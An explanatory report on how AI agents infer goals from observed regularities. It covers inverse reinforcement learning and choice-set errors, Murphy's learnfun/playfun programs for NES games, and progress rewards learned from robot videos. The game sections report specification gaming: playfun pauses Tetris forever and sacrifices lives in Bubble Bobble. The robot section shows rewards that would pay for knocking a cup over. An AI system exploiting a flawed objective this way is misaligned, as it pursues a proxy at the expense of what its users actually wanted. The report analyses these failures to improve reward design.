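# How agents infer objectives from statistical regularities in observed states

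## What does it mean to infer an objective from a regularity?

Some methods in artificial intelligence give an agent a goal that nobody has stated, rated or ranked, by deriving it from a regularity the agent can observe in the world. For example, suppose Alice tells her household robot to go to the purple door but forgets to mention a vase on the shortest path. A robot that considers only its instructions will walk straight into the vase. But Alice has been moving around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) argues that the robot can reasonably conclude that she cares about the vase, because most ways of moving around the room would eventually have broken it and Alice evidently avoided them.

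A few terms make the question precise. A *state* is a description of the environment at one moment: where the robot stands, where the vase is, whether it is whole. A *feature* is a measurable property of a state, such as the number of broken vases. A *reward function* gives each state a number, which the agent tries to make large over time. Shah and colleagues use a common form in which the reward is a weighted sum of features:

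r(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

Learning what Alice wants then means learning the weights θ. A clearly negative weight on broken vases means she minds them, and a weight near zero means she doesn't.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds a good policy by trial and error. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from *demonstrations*, which are recorded sequences of states (sometimes with actions) from someone doing a task, and infers a reward function that would explain them. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, but with enough data the method can be very useful. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a model of travellers' route preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, which they believe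 is the largest published application of the method. The model's recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

People make mistakes, so an agent that reads goals off behaviour needs a model of error. The usual one is the *Boltzmann-rational* person, who picks better actions more often, but not always. Write Q(s, a) for the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s. The probability of each action is then proportional to the exponential of its value:

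P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, b))

The sum runs over every available action b, and β sets how reliably the person picks better actions. If two actions differ in value by 1, the person picks the better one about 73% of the time with β = 1, more than 99% with β = 5, and 50% with β = 0. Economists arrived at the same formula from a different assumption, as Rawat and Rust show. In their models, people always take the best option, but they weigh some things the observer can't see, so their choices look random.

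Two quantities from information theory measure how much an agent learns from an observation. *Entropy*, −Σ p log₂ p, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right. *Mutual information* is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose someone reports the result of an unseen fair coin toss but gets it wrong one time in ten. The report reduces the listener's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47, so the mutual information between the report and the toss is 0.53 bits.

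The same calculation works for the vase. Suppose the robot starts at even odds on whether Alice cares about the vase. If she cares, the vase certainly survives. If she doesn't, her ordinary movements would have broken it half the time. Seeing the vase intact then raises the probability that she cares from 1/2 to 2/3, and on average the vase's condition provides 0.31 bits of information about whether she cares. If the vase were in a corner where a careless Alice would have hit it only one time in ten, this average would drop to 0.05 bits. If it were somewhere she never goes, the average would be zero.

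### Evidence for a goal, or a substitute for one

Each of those figures depends on a model of how Alice would have moved if she cared and how she would have moved if she didn't. An agent needs such a model whenever it uses a regularity as evidence. Someone acting on a hidden goal produced what the agent sees, and the agent reasons backwards to that goal. The agent also has to know how the world changes by itself. Without that knowledge, a robot can hardly tell whether a person brought about some feature of a room or whether it would have been there anyway. Shah and colleagues give their robot this knowledge, an assumption they call unrealistic.

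A designer can also use a regularity as a *substitute* for the goal, so that the agent treats the regularity as a score and tries to increase it. This requires no hidden goal or model of a person, so the agent learns nothing about the particular person it serves and can't notice if that person wants something else. The design can still be sensible if the score correlates with success in most tasks, or measures something most people would like more of, because the agent then has something useful to pursue and can't infer the wrong goal.

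Two of the four kinds of regularity in this report are easy to classify. A single observed state, like Alice's room, is evidence of what a person wants. The best-known method for using it, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, considers the histories that could have led to that state. Control over the future is a substitute for the person's objective. An agent that maximises a person's *empowerment*, roughly how much the person's actions could shape what happens next, pursues the same quantity whether the person wants to travel the world or sit still.

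Rising quantities and frequently visited states are harder to classify. Both usually come from watching somebody, but without a model of that person they are closer to substitutes than to evidence. The program learnfun, for example, looks for numbers in a video game's memory that go up while a person plays. It has no model of why they went up, and it adopts their rise as the objective. An agent that scores a state by how often people occupy it does much the same. A model of the person would turn either signal into proper evidence. The kind of inverse reinforcement learning that Shah and colleagues build on does this for frequencies by finding a reward under which a noisily rational person would encounter each feature about as often as the demonstrator did.

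### Reading behaviour as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose one recipe for building the missing model. Treat whatever the person did as a choice from a set of options, and ask which reward functions would make that choice a good one. The recipe needs the set of options, C, and a *grounding function*, ψ, which translates each option into a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions). The translation matters because a spoken sentence or a press of the off switch has no reward of its own, while the behaviour it stands for does. The Boltzmann model then gives the probability of choosing option c:

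P(c | r, C) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ in C. If an option could stand for several trajectories, the formula uses their average reward. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of candidate reward functions that predicted the person's choice and lowers the probability of the others.

One reason to choose the Boltzmann formula is that it requires few assumptions. Suppose the agent knows only that the person falls short of the best option by some fixed amount on average. Many probability distributions fit that description. The Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy of these, so using it adds no further assumption about how the person chooses.

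For a comparison the recipe is almost trivial. The options are the two trajectories on the screen, and the grounding function leaves them as they are. When a person switches a robot off, the options are to press the button or do nothing. Pressing stands for a trajectory in which the robot stays where it is from then on, and doing nothing stands for the trajectory it was about to follow, so the press amounts to a comparison between the two. For Alice's room, the options are all the states in which she could have left it, and each one stands for an even spread over the histories that end there. (Shah and colleagues' own calculation differs slightly: it adds up the probabilities of the histories, where Jeon and colleagues average the rewards.)

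The choice is "implicit" because nobody shows the robot a list of the rooms Alice could have left behind, and Jeon and colleagues warn that the agent may get the list wrong. This matters because a choice is informative only relative to its alternatives. For example, a robot told not to go into the water could comply by never moving. If it considers what else the person could have said, it can work out that they don't want this, because someone who wanted a motionless robot would have asked for one.

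Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, duller pack that contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will conclude that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

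They then ran simulations in gridworlds, which are small maps made of squares. A simulated person demonstrated a route, and the robot was wrong about which routes the person could have taken. The researchers measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the true options. Median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch they tried, so the error often made no difference to behaviour. Mean regret was 0.23 when the person could not have taken the best route but the robot's list included every route they could have taken. When the list also left out some of those routes, mean regret was 2.06, and the worst single case reached 24.7. In the worst cases, the person's route was the lowest-scoring one on the robot's list, so the robot inferred the opposite of the truth, that the person preferred long routes through lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a list that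 is too long.

A wrong guess about β does less damage. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a demonstrator who is more random than the learner assumes behaves exactly like one with a scaled-down reward. The inferred reward therefore still ranks outcomes in the right order. Its scale still matters when the agent has to weigh it against an explicit instruction, as the robot at the purple door does.

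### Why these signals are weak

A *weak signal* is evidence that correlates with what people want but that nobody produced in order to tell the agent. Research on deliberate feedback suggests that direct judgments, such as comparisons, don't always carry more information than other kinds of evidence. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how far different kinds of feedback narrow down the possible reward functions. With only five pieces of feedback in a small gridworld, demonstrations narrowed them more than comparisons did, but with unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them more. In another test, on maps with lava, emergency stops did better than randomly chosen comparisons because the stops clustered at the edge of the lava, while two random routes rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

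Comparisons and ratings also only partly determine an objective. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, point out that a comparison does not settle trade-offs beyond the alternatives compared, and that a rating gives an order but not the strength of the preference. In their model, a rater has a noisy private impression of quality and reports, for example, a 3 whenever that impression falls between two cut-off points. The cut-offs need not be evenly spaced, so the difference in quality between a 2 and a 3 may not equal the difference between a 4 and a 5.

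When a person gives comparisons or ratings, they are trying to inform the agent, and both know the options, which are two clips or the whole numbers from one to five. The agent therefore knows which terms belong in the denominator of the formula for P(c | r, C). With an observed state, it has to guess them, and a wrong guess can reverse the conclusion, as it does with the peanuts. The grounding is also vaguer, because many histories can end in the same tidy room. People who know that a robot is learning from them can adapt their feedback to what it can interpret, but Jeon and colleagues note that this applies only to deliberate communication, not to sources like the state of a room.

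A person's behaviour also carries no information about how much they care about a feature that would have had the same value whatever they did. Such a feature adds the same amount to the reward of every option, and that amount cancels out of the top and bottom of the formula. Shah and colleagues showed this with a room in which a vase stood far from any sensible route for Alice but directly on the robot's. The robot knew where Alice had started, inferred a weight near zero for broken vases, and broke the vase. Asking Alice directly avoids this problem, because an answer that matches her real attitude 19 times in 20 carries 0.71 bits wherever the vase is.

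The same cancellation separates a goal from a *nuisance variable*, a quantity that changes along with success but is no part of it. For example, a game's timer goes up however the player plays. An agent that reasons about the player's options correctly learns nothing about the goal from the timer, but one that takes rising numbers as its objective without considering those options can mistake the timer for part of the goal. Inferring goals from frequently visited states raises the same difficulty, since people may spend a lot of time in a corridor only because every route goes through it.

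Reasoning about options can be computationally difficult, though, which helps to explain why designers skip it. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, observe that treating a demonstration as a choice among all possible behaviours can require a sum over a huge or infinite set. Their method avoids this by comparing demonstrations only with trajectories that the agent has observed.

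Control over the future fits the recipe worst, because the person has not chosen anything. The closest match in Jeon and colleagues' scheme is a *proxy reward*, a reward function that the agent treats as the designer's choice among the functions they might have written. On that reading, a decision to maximise empowerment is evidence that the designer expected it to work well in the settings they had in mind, but not evidence about the person who lives with the agent.

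## Can a program learn what winning means from the numbers that rise?

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) presents two programs that play games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s home console, after one short recording of a person playing. The first, learnfun, derives a set of objectives from the recording. The second, playfun, searches for button presses that make those objectives rise. The paper appeared on 1 April in the proceedings of SIGBOVIK, a joke conference for computer scientists, and much of it is funny, but the programs are real and anyone can run the code.

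The console suits the idea because it has only 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, each holding a whole number from 0 to 255, and its games usually keep each important fact in a fixed place. In Super Mario Bros., for example, byte 1887 holds the current world, byte 1888 the current level and byte 1879 the number of lives. An emulator, a program that imitates the console, gives access to all of these bytes and can save the game at any moment and return to it later. Learnfun uses only the memory, not the picture or sound, and has no information about what each byte means. Its one assumption about every game is that winning consists of some number going up.

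### Putting the bytes in order

A single byte often can't represent progress. In Super Mario Bros. the level after 1-4 is 2-1, so the level number drops even though the player has advanced. Murphy handles this with a *lexicographic ordering*, which ranks memory states the way people alphabetise words.

The ordering is a list of memory locations, L₁ to Lₖ. To compare two memories, the program starts with the byte at L₁. If the two memories differ there, the one with the larger byte ranks higher and the program ignores the rest of the list. If they are equal there, the program moves on to L₂, and so on. With world first and level second, 2-1 ranks above 1-4 because its world number is larger. The same method works for a score that takes up several bytes, and it can combine values that have little to do with each other, such as the world, the number of lives and part of the score.

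Most lists of locations are useless, so the paper sets three conditions. An ordering is *valid* for a recording if no memory ranks below the one before it. It is *tight* if each location on the list rises at least once from one memory to the next while all the locations before it on the list stay the same. This excludes bytes that never change. A tight valid ordering is *maximal* if adding any other location to the end would make it invalid or no longer tight.

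Learnfun builds an ordering like this:

1. Start with an empty list, under which all memories tie.
2. Find every pair of consecutive memories that the list leaves tied.
3. Collect the unused locations whose bytes never fall across those pairs and rise across at least one of them.
4. Pick one of these at random, add it to the end of the list and return to step 2. If there are none, stop.

Once a byte on the list has put a pair of states in order, the bytes below it don't affect the order of that pair. A lower byte can therefore decrease from the first state to the second, which is why the level number can drop when the world number rises.

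### A worked example

Suppose a recording has only four frames, and only four bytes change:

| Frame | World | Level | Frame counter | Enemy health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 0 |

Level alone is not a valid ordering, because it falls from 3 to 1 at the end. World rises once and never falls, so it can go first on the list. That leaves the first three frames tied. Level rises across those frames, so it can go second. The ordering (world, level) then runs (1,1), (1,2), (1,3), (2,1). It is valid and tight, and it is maximal because no ties remain.

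Enemy health falls at every step, so it can't come first in the ordering. It can't come after world either, because it falls in both pairs where world is tied. Learnfun therefore excludes it, although an enemy losing health may be the most direct sign of success in the table.

The frame counter only measures time, but it rises at every step, so Learnfun can put it first. It then forms a complete ordering by itself because it leaves no ties. Learnfun can also put it second, after world. The possible results are therefore (world, level), (world, frame counter) or the frame counter alone. If Learnfun chooses evenly among the candidates at each step, three in four of the orderings it produces will include the frame counter.

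### How much each ordering counts

Learnfun generates many orderings because any one of them may be poor. For example, it might pick a high byte of the score that goes up only once in the whole recording. It skips everything before the first button press, when the memory holds start-up values. It then runs the procedure on various slices of the rest as well as the whole, because Mario's position falls whenever he steps back to get round an obstacle. Murphy takes 50 orderings from the whole recording and three from each tenth of it. He takes others from widely spaced memories (every 100th, 250th or 1,000th) to catch numbers that rise slowly overall despite brief falls. His recording of Super Mario Bros. had about 4,000 frames, a little over a minute of play. The widest spacing therefore left only about four memories, so a table as short as the one above is realistic.

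An ordering that never falls within its own slice may still fall elsewhere. Learnfun therefore gives each one a weight based on the whole recording. It collects every distinct combination of values that the ordering's locations take and sorts them from lowest to highest. The *value fraction* of a memory M is the share of these that rank below it:

VF(M) = (distinct recorded values below M) / (all distinct recorded values)

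The weight is the final value fraction minus the initial one, or zero if the result is negative:

weight = max(0, VF(last memory) − VF(first memory))

In the example, (world, level) takes four distinct values in rising order. Its value fractions are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so its weight is 0.75. The frame counter also takes four distinct values in rising order, so it gets the same weight, and the calculation does not distinguish elapsed time from real progress.

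In a longer recording, the clock can even get a higher weight than the world number. An ordering that climbs from its lowest to its highest value through n distinct values has a weight of 1 − 1/n. World alone takes two values in the table and would get 0.5, while a counter with thousands of values would get almost 1. Learnfun would usually add more bytes after world, which narrows the gap, but the formula still favours quantities that change in many small steps, as timers do. However, a one-byte counter that ticks every frame can't be valid for a whole recording, because it returns to zero after 256 frames, or about four seconds. But many counters tick more slowly or take up several bytes, and lexicographic orderings handle multi-byte numbers well.

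For the whole Super Mario Bros. recording, learnfun found an ordering of 43 memory locations that never fell, but Murphy thought it a poor objective. It stayed flat for long stretches and climbed smoothly between levels, when button presses have no effect. He suspects that those climbs were timers. The ordering also includes byte 1888, the level, but not byte 1887, the world, presumably because the player never left World 1. Without the world byte, it could treat the step from 1-4 to 2-1 as a setback. Murphy preferred the orderings built from every 100th memory snapshot, which were noisy from moment to moment but rose well over the whole recording.

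A longer recording of the same kind would not remove the timers, because learnfun would still ignore what else the player could have done. In *Bot that plays NES games by making numbers go higher*, a 2013 forum discussion, Patashu suggested a partial remedy in which the program would detect which numbers go up whatever it does and gradually reduce their weight. Patashu also saw a problem with this, because a counter that always rises during normal play might stop while the character is dying and become useful at that moment. A recording with few or no deaths would not reveal this.

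### Searching through possible futures

Learnfun also splits the player's button presses into ten-frame chunks called *motifs* and counts how often each occurs. Playfun builds most of its attempts from these motifs, because random presses rarely achieve anything. When Murphy tried choosing the best input at every frame instead, Mario at best twitched in place.

The working version of Playfun keeps 40 *futures*, each a planned sequence of 50 to 800 frames of button presses. At each step it considers 40 candidates for the next ten frames, most taken from the starts of those futures. It tries each candidate in the emulator, plays all 40 futures from the resulting position, and compares the memory at the end of each with the memory at the start. Roughly, a future scores well if heavily weighted orderings have gone up. Playfun commits to the candidate with the best prospects, then replaces the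 worst futures with random ones or variations on the best. Each sixth of a second of play can therefore take 1,600 simulations, and 16 seconds of play took about an hour on a fast desktop computer.

All the candidates last ten frames, so a timer that runs regardless of the buttons pressed adds the same amount to each and can't change which one wins. This makes timers less harmful than their weights suggest. A timer that comes first in an ordering and changes every frame still wastes that ordering, because nothing after it has any effect. Timers also interfere wherever playfun measures progress over time instead of comparing candidates. For example, playfun makes a motif more likely after it seems to have produced progress, and waiting often seemed to do so because the frame counters and the game's position in its music kept advancing. During development, the motif "press no buttons" sometimes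 took over until every future consisted of doing nothing. Murphy responded by capping each motif's weight and keeping some of the futures completely random.

### How a bug in the weights stopped Mario

Murphy developed both programs on Super Mario Bros., and for a long time they struggled with its second level, 1-2. At one point in the level, a ledge with four coins leads to a dead end, and the way forward is below, among enemies. Coins raise the score, so Mario jumped onto the ledge. He then jumped against the wall until time ran out. The counters kept rising while he was there, and a glitch that scrolls the screen slightly added a little more apparent progress.

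This looks like a failure to plan ahead, and Murphy treated it as one. He spent about six weekends and thousands of hours of processor time on it, and added a backtracking step in which playfun returns to a stretch of recent play and tries to replace it with a better one. Backtracking did not get Mario off the ledge, and it introduced another timer effect. It can compare sequences of different lengths, and if an objective includes a frame counter, a shorter sequence scores lower than an equally good longer one.

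The real problem was in learnfun, which added up the changes in value fraction from each memory to the next. This sum should equal the final value minus the initial one, but the code began from an imaginary memory with a value fraction of zero, so every weight was just the final value fraction. An ordering that fell from 0.9 to 0.6 during the recording should have got a weight of zero, but it got 0.6, the same as one that climbed from 0 to 0.6. Playfun was therefore trying to increase some numbers that had gone down while the person was playing well.

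Murphy found the mistake in the weights while writing the paper, after a run with unusually extensive search had used about a thousand hours of processor time. In that run Mario took the coins, ran out of time, lost all his lives, started again and reached the same place. With the weights corrected, he took the coins, jumped back down almost immediately and finished the level. Extra search had not helped, but changing the objective did. This is the paper's best evidence about the cause of any failure, although it was not a controlled experiment. Murphy concluded that the orderings and their weights needed more work than the search, and that a simpler search might be enough.

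The corrected version cleared 1-1 every time and 1-2 on each of about three attempts. It also found moves that few people would try. In one, Mario bounces off an enemy and rises towards the feet of a second one above him. He should die, but the game counts any contact with an enemy while Mario is moving downwards as a stomp, even if the enemy is overhead. Mario has just started to fall when they touch, so he kills the enemy and gets a second bounce, which takes him to a platform he could not otherwise have reached. The recording that learnfun learned from did not include this trick. Playfun found it because the objective covers only where the numbers end up, not how a person would get them there.

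At the start of 1-3, Mario jumped straight into the first pit. Murphy attributes this to a weak objective and limited search. Dying there sent Mario back only one screen, the objective didn't include the number of lives, and the other futures were probably making little progress. The omission of lives is unsurprising, since an ordering can't include a count that never rises in the recording. Mario avoids enemies mainly because death eventually returns him to a checkpoint, which lowers other numbers. The memory hardly changes until that reset, so playfun can avoid a death only if its futures run long enough to include the reset.

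A program with hand-written goals did better. Patashu pointed out that BisqBot, an earlier program for the same game, had to be programmed to treat moving right and collecting power-ups as good and dying as bad. Another participant in the discussion noted that BisqBot had got several worlds into the game, while playfun only reached level 1-3. The two programs also searched differently, so the goals may not explain the whole gap.

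### The other games

Murphy ran the programs on six more games with the settings he had tuned for Mario, using one recording of his own play for each game. He did not run the search with a game's true objective, which would have shown how much of each failure came from the learned goal and how much from the search. For most games, we have to infer the cause from watching what the program did.

Pac-Man is the clearest case of limited search. The score is a good objective, and Murphy thinks a good planner could probably complete the game using the score alone. Playfun dodged ghosts precisely, at one point slipping in and out of a tiny gap between two of them. But it often left nearby dots uneaten, and eventually Pac-Man was so far from the remaining dots that none of the futures it searched reached them. With nothing to gain from any move, he ran into the ghosts and died on the first level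 with 13 dots left.

The results in Hudson's Adventure Island, another game about running to the right, were similar to those in Mario. The hero cleared several levels but sometimes jumped into holes, probably for the same reason Mario did.

In The Karate Kid, the program plays poorly because it assumes that winning means a rising number. The main aim in a fight is to reduce the opponent's health, which learnfun can't represent, as in the four-frame example. The character used up his strongest kicks immediately, sometimes faced away from his opponent and took little care to avoid damage. Even so, he got further than the recording, which covered two of the four opponents. He reached the final round, where both fighters fell to zero health at once and the game awarded the tie to the computer's side. Other numbers evidently rose often enough during good fighting to guide the program somewhat.

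Murphy had expected playfun to do worse at Bubble Bobble, in which two dinosaurs trap monsters in bubbles, because its single-screen caves offer no obvious direction of progress. But playfun reached level 5, while his recording stopped at the beginning of level 4. Early on, it deliberately lost lives. Murphy thought it did this because a dead dinosaur reappears in a corner, which made dying a quick way to get there. An objective that included the number of lives might have prevented this.

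Later, on the last life, playfun began to pause the game when its futures looked bad. Pausing was among the motifs because the recording included the presses of the start button needed to begin the game. A paused game probably still registered as modest progress, because the position in the music kept advancing. In this game, pausing also made up for limited search, since playfun could throw out bad futures and generate new ones while the monsters stood still. Once it paused for about a thousand frames, until it found a good future, and then killed three monsters in quick succession. Murphy, who also publishes as Tom 7, is more critical of frequent pausing in *Learnfun & Playfun* (Tom 7, 2013), his notes on the code. He writes that if the program pauses a lot, it "probably has no idea what it's doing". He suggests removing the extra presses from the recording, but leaves it to users to decide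 whether that is cheating.

Playfun did worst at Tetris, where it cleared no lines and Murphy judged its placement of the pieces worse than random. Each piece earns a few points when it lands, so the program probably gained by dropping pieces quickly instead of fitting them together. Clearing a line takes many well-placed pieces, and short futures made of random motifs would seldom include a cleared line. The objectives were also flawed because menus took up the first fifth of the recording and some of the orderings were frame counters that rose smoothly from beginning to end. When the next piece was about to end the game, playfun paused and never resumed, likely for the same reason it paused in Bubble Bobble. Some counters continue during a pause, while the end of the game would presumably reset numbers that the objective includes. In Tetris, though, no better future was ever going to appear,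 so playfun stayed paused.

The pause has become a stock example of AI systems that exploit a badly written goal. *Goal Misgeneralisation*, an online list of such cases, includes both the Tetris pause and the deaths in Bubble Bobble, and gives the faulty goal in each as "Maximize score". But nobody gave playfun the score or any other goal. It was increasing a weighted mixture of bytes that had risen during a recording, which included timers and probably the score. An agent that only maximised the Tetris score would gain nothing by pausing, but one that also counts a timer would. In this case, the inference itself seems to have supplied the reason to pause.

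Another game, Color a Dinosaur, has no objective to find, because the player fills in a picture and can't win or lose. In this game, playfun coloured two dinosaurs more or less at random. Murphy reports in the abstract of a talk, *Learnfun and Playfun*, that the approach works on dozens of games without modification, with results that range from impressive to "hilariously bad".

### Letting numbers fall

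The obvious fix for The Karate Kid is to count decreases in some numbers as progress. Murphy proposed storing a comparison rule with each location in an ordering, so that one byte might have to rise and another to fall. Enemy health in the four-frame example would then form a valid ordering with a weight of 0.75. Another rule would handle bytes that represent negative numbers, as he believes Mario's velocity does. He thought this was promising but expected it to cause *overfitting*, in which a method finds patterns that hold in its data only by chance. He warned that with more rules available, most short sequences would fit one of them.

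Suppose all 2,048 bytes held unrelated random numbers. Ignoring ties, each byte would have a 1 in 24 chance of rising through four memories in a row, so about 85 would do so by luck. Allowing falls as well would double that to about 171. The problem of chance matches gets worse further down an ordering, where few ties remain. If only one pair of memories is still tied, a byte currently has to rise between them to be added. With both directions allowed, any byte that changes between them would qualify.

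Longer slices would remove most of these accidents, but not the numbers that fall steadily for reasons other than success. A countdown clock would qualify as an objective as easily as an opponent's health. So would the player's own health in a hard fight, and playfun would then treat being hit as progress.

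## Do rewards learned from progress in robot videos avoid the same errors?

Many robotics researchers now use a rule much like learnfun's. They train a neural network on videos of someone completing a task to predict how far through the video a frame lies. When a robot later attempts the task, it earns a *progress reward* whenever the network's prediction rises. The main advantage of this reward is that it gives feedback throughout an attempt, whereas an untrained robot rewarded only for success learns nothing until it happens to succeed.

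In the simplest version, frame t of a video with T frames has the label t/T. The network sees the picture, and often an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs an estimate p of the label. A common way to turn this into a reward for each step is

r = γ·p(next frame) − p(current frame)

Here γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for slightly less. If we ignore γ, a robot that moves from p = 0.40 to p = 0.45 earns 0.05, and it loses the same amount if it slips back. The rewards over a whole attempt add up to the final p minus the initial p, so the robot can't gain reward by going round in circles.

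This form is called *potential-based shaping*. As *ProgAgent* (2026) notes, it is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. The guarantee applies when the designer adds the shaping term to a reward for the real task. Mistakes in p can then slow the robot's learning, but the real task still defines success. If the progress prediction is the only reward, its mistakes become part of the goal.

Elapsed time measures progress perfectly if each step before the goal carries a penalty of 1 and the demonstrator always takes the fastest route. The remaining penalty at any frame is then the number of steps left, which falls by 1 per frame. So unlike learnfun, the label t/T contains a model of the demonstrator, but that model assumes the demonstrator never makes a mistake. The label also gives no information about situations the demonstrator never encountered.

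### How TimeRewarder works

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, show the network two frames instead of one. It has to predict the signed distance between frame u and frame v as a share of the video:

d(u, v) = (v − u) / (T − 1)

In a video of 101 frames, the distance from frame 20 to frame 45 is 0.25, and the distance in reverse is −0.25. The reversed pairs give the network examples of going backwards, even though every video shows a success. Training uses close pairs more often than distant ones because the robot's reward depends on small changes. The network also sorts its answer into 20 bins instead of giving a single number, which helps it register brief decisive moments, such as a ball leaving the table.

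During reinforcement learning, the robot's reward at each step is the predicted distance from the old frame to the new one, plus a bonus when the simulator reports success. Liu and colleagues set the bonus to ten times the largest progress reward in the first 100 attempts.

Liu and colleagues tested TimeRewarder on ten tasks from Meta-World, a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or dropping a basketball into a basket. For each task, the network learned from 100 videos of a hand-written controller, without a record of the controller's actions. The robot then practiced for 200,000 steps. TimeRewarder reached almost perfect success on nine of the ten tasks. It also learned faster and reached a higher final success rate on nine tasks than every other method, including three other progress rewards and three methods that compare the robot's video with the controller's.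 It outperformed Meta-World's hand-designed reward on nine tasks as well. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the limited guidance that the hand-designed reward gives before the gripper touches anything.

On three tasks, Liu and colleagues also gave the network a single Meta-World video and 20 videos of people doing a real-world version of the task. The mixture worked much better than either source alone.

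VIP, one of the methods compared with TimeRewarder, represents each image as a point in an abstract space and measures progress by the distance to a picture of the finished task. Liu and colleagues found that its training objective has no lowest value. For a video with N steps, they constructed solutions in which the loss is 1 − γᴺc, where c sets the scale of the distances, so the network can keep reducing its loss by increasing the distances without limit. In practice VIP often learns a sensible solution, but nothing guarantees it. In one failed attempt to open a window, the robot made the right motion in mid-air without touching the handle. VIP wrongly registered progress because the motion looked right, while TimeRewarder's score rose only when the robot made contact.

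### The dropped cup

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, and one of the successful recordings includes an accident. The last column is a rough judgment of how much of the task is complete.

| Frame | What happens | Time label | Sensible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The cup stands on the table | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | The gripper closes on the cup | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | The cup reaches the edge of the shelf | 0.4 | 0.8 |
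| 5 | The cup slips and lands on the table | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 7 | The gripper closes on the cup again | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 9 | The cup reaches the edge again | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 10 | The cup stands on the shelf | 1 | 1 |

Between frames 4 and 5, the time label rises by 0.1 while the sensible score falls by 0.7. If the reward followed the labels exactly, the robot would receive as much for dropping the cup as for one frame of careful lifting.

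A network that is given one picture at a time can't reproduce the labels exactly, though. Frames 4 and 9 look the same, so its best prediction for both is the average, 0.65. If the cup lands upright where it started, frame 5 looks like frame 0 and gets 0.25. Dropping the cup then lowers the prediction by 0.4, which is roughly right. The labels were wrong, but the network couldn't match them by tracking time because its input didn't include a clock. Learnfun lacked this protection because the memory it searched included the frame counter.

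The protection fails if the accident leaves a visible trace. Suppose the cup lands on its side. No earlier frame looks like that, so the network learns to score it 0.5. The robot then loses only 0.15 for the drop, and it gains 0.5 if it knocks the cup over at the start.

Averaging also causes errors in tasks that require passing through the same position twice. Liu and colleagues describe a hand that reaches towards a drawer and later withdraws through the same position. The first visit is four steps from the goal and the second is one step away, but a network that can't tell them apart predicts 2.5 for both. They suggest giving the network several past frames. This would fix the drawer example, but in the cup recording the extra frames would let the network distinguish the first grasp from the second and reproduce the misleading labels more closely.

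### A test that a clock would pass

The usual test for a progress model is *value-order correlation*. Researchers run the model on successful videos it hasn't seen and correlate its scores with the order of the frames. The correlation is 1 if the scores always rise and about 0 if they are unrelated to time. TimeRewarder did better on this test than VIP and a language-model judge.

A model that reported the time without using the image would score exactly 1. On the seven frames in the table, the sensible score would have a rank correlation of only 0.73, so the test would rank it below the model that reported only the time.

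Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, demonstrated the problem on 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks, including natural failures. Annotators marked each moment when part of the task was completed or undone. A control that used only elapsed time scored 1.000 on value-order correlation, higher than any of the 27 evaluators in the study, but detected no setbacks.

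The real evaluators show a similar gap. RoboReward, a model that grades robot videos, had a correlation of 0.81 but registered only 4% of the setbacks. Robometer, which predicts progress and success, had 0.83 and registered 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest correlation of any real evaluator, 0.93, and registered 24% when it saw the whole video in order. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the best balance between catching setbacks and avoiding false alarms, but missed about three-quarters of the setbacks. In one video, a robot putting books away knocks over the whole shelf. Five of the nine evaluators that Liang and colleagues plotted lowered their scores when the shelf fell, but two ended higher than before.

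### Ways to repair the labels

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that time labels assume a later frame is closer to completion. They add that progress can depend on what happened earlier, so a single frame may not contain enough information to judge it. Liang and colleagues identify two situations that time labels leave out. In one, a robot makes the right motion without the right effect, and in the other, it achieves something and then loses it. Successful demonstrations contain few examples of either.

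The easiest fix is to edit the videos. ReWiND, for example, plays parts of successful videos backwards and trains the network to give them lower scores. It also marks the position of only the first frame, so the network can't use frame numbers to measure progress. World Value Models repeats some frames to imitate a stall. These edits are limited because real accidents happen forwards in time. A reversed video of a robot lifting a cup shows the robot lowering it carefully, which looks very different from a drop.

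A network can learn to score progress from comparisons, without exact percentages. A person or a language model decides which of two moments shows more progress, and the network learns scores that agree with those decisions. Comparing moments is usually easier than rating each one, but it gives only their order. Errors can also accumulate if a method estimates total progress from a chain of small comparisons.

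A language model can also judge progress directly. GVL shuffles a video's frames so that the model can't rely on their order, then asks it how complete the task is in each frame. This requires no training on robots. But Zhang and colleagues regard such scores as general knowledge about what success looks like, and say they still need calibration before they can serve as a reward.

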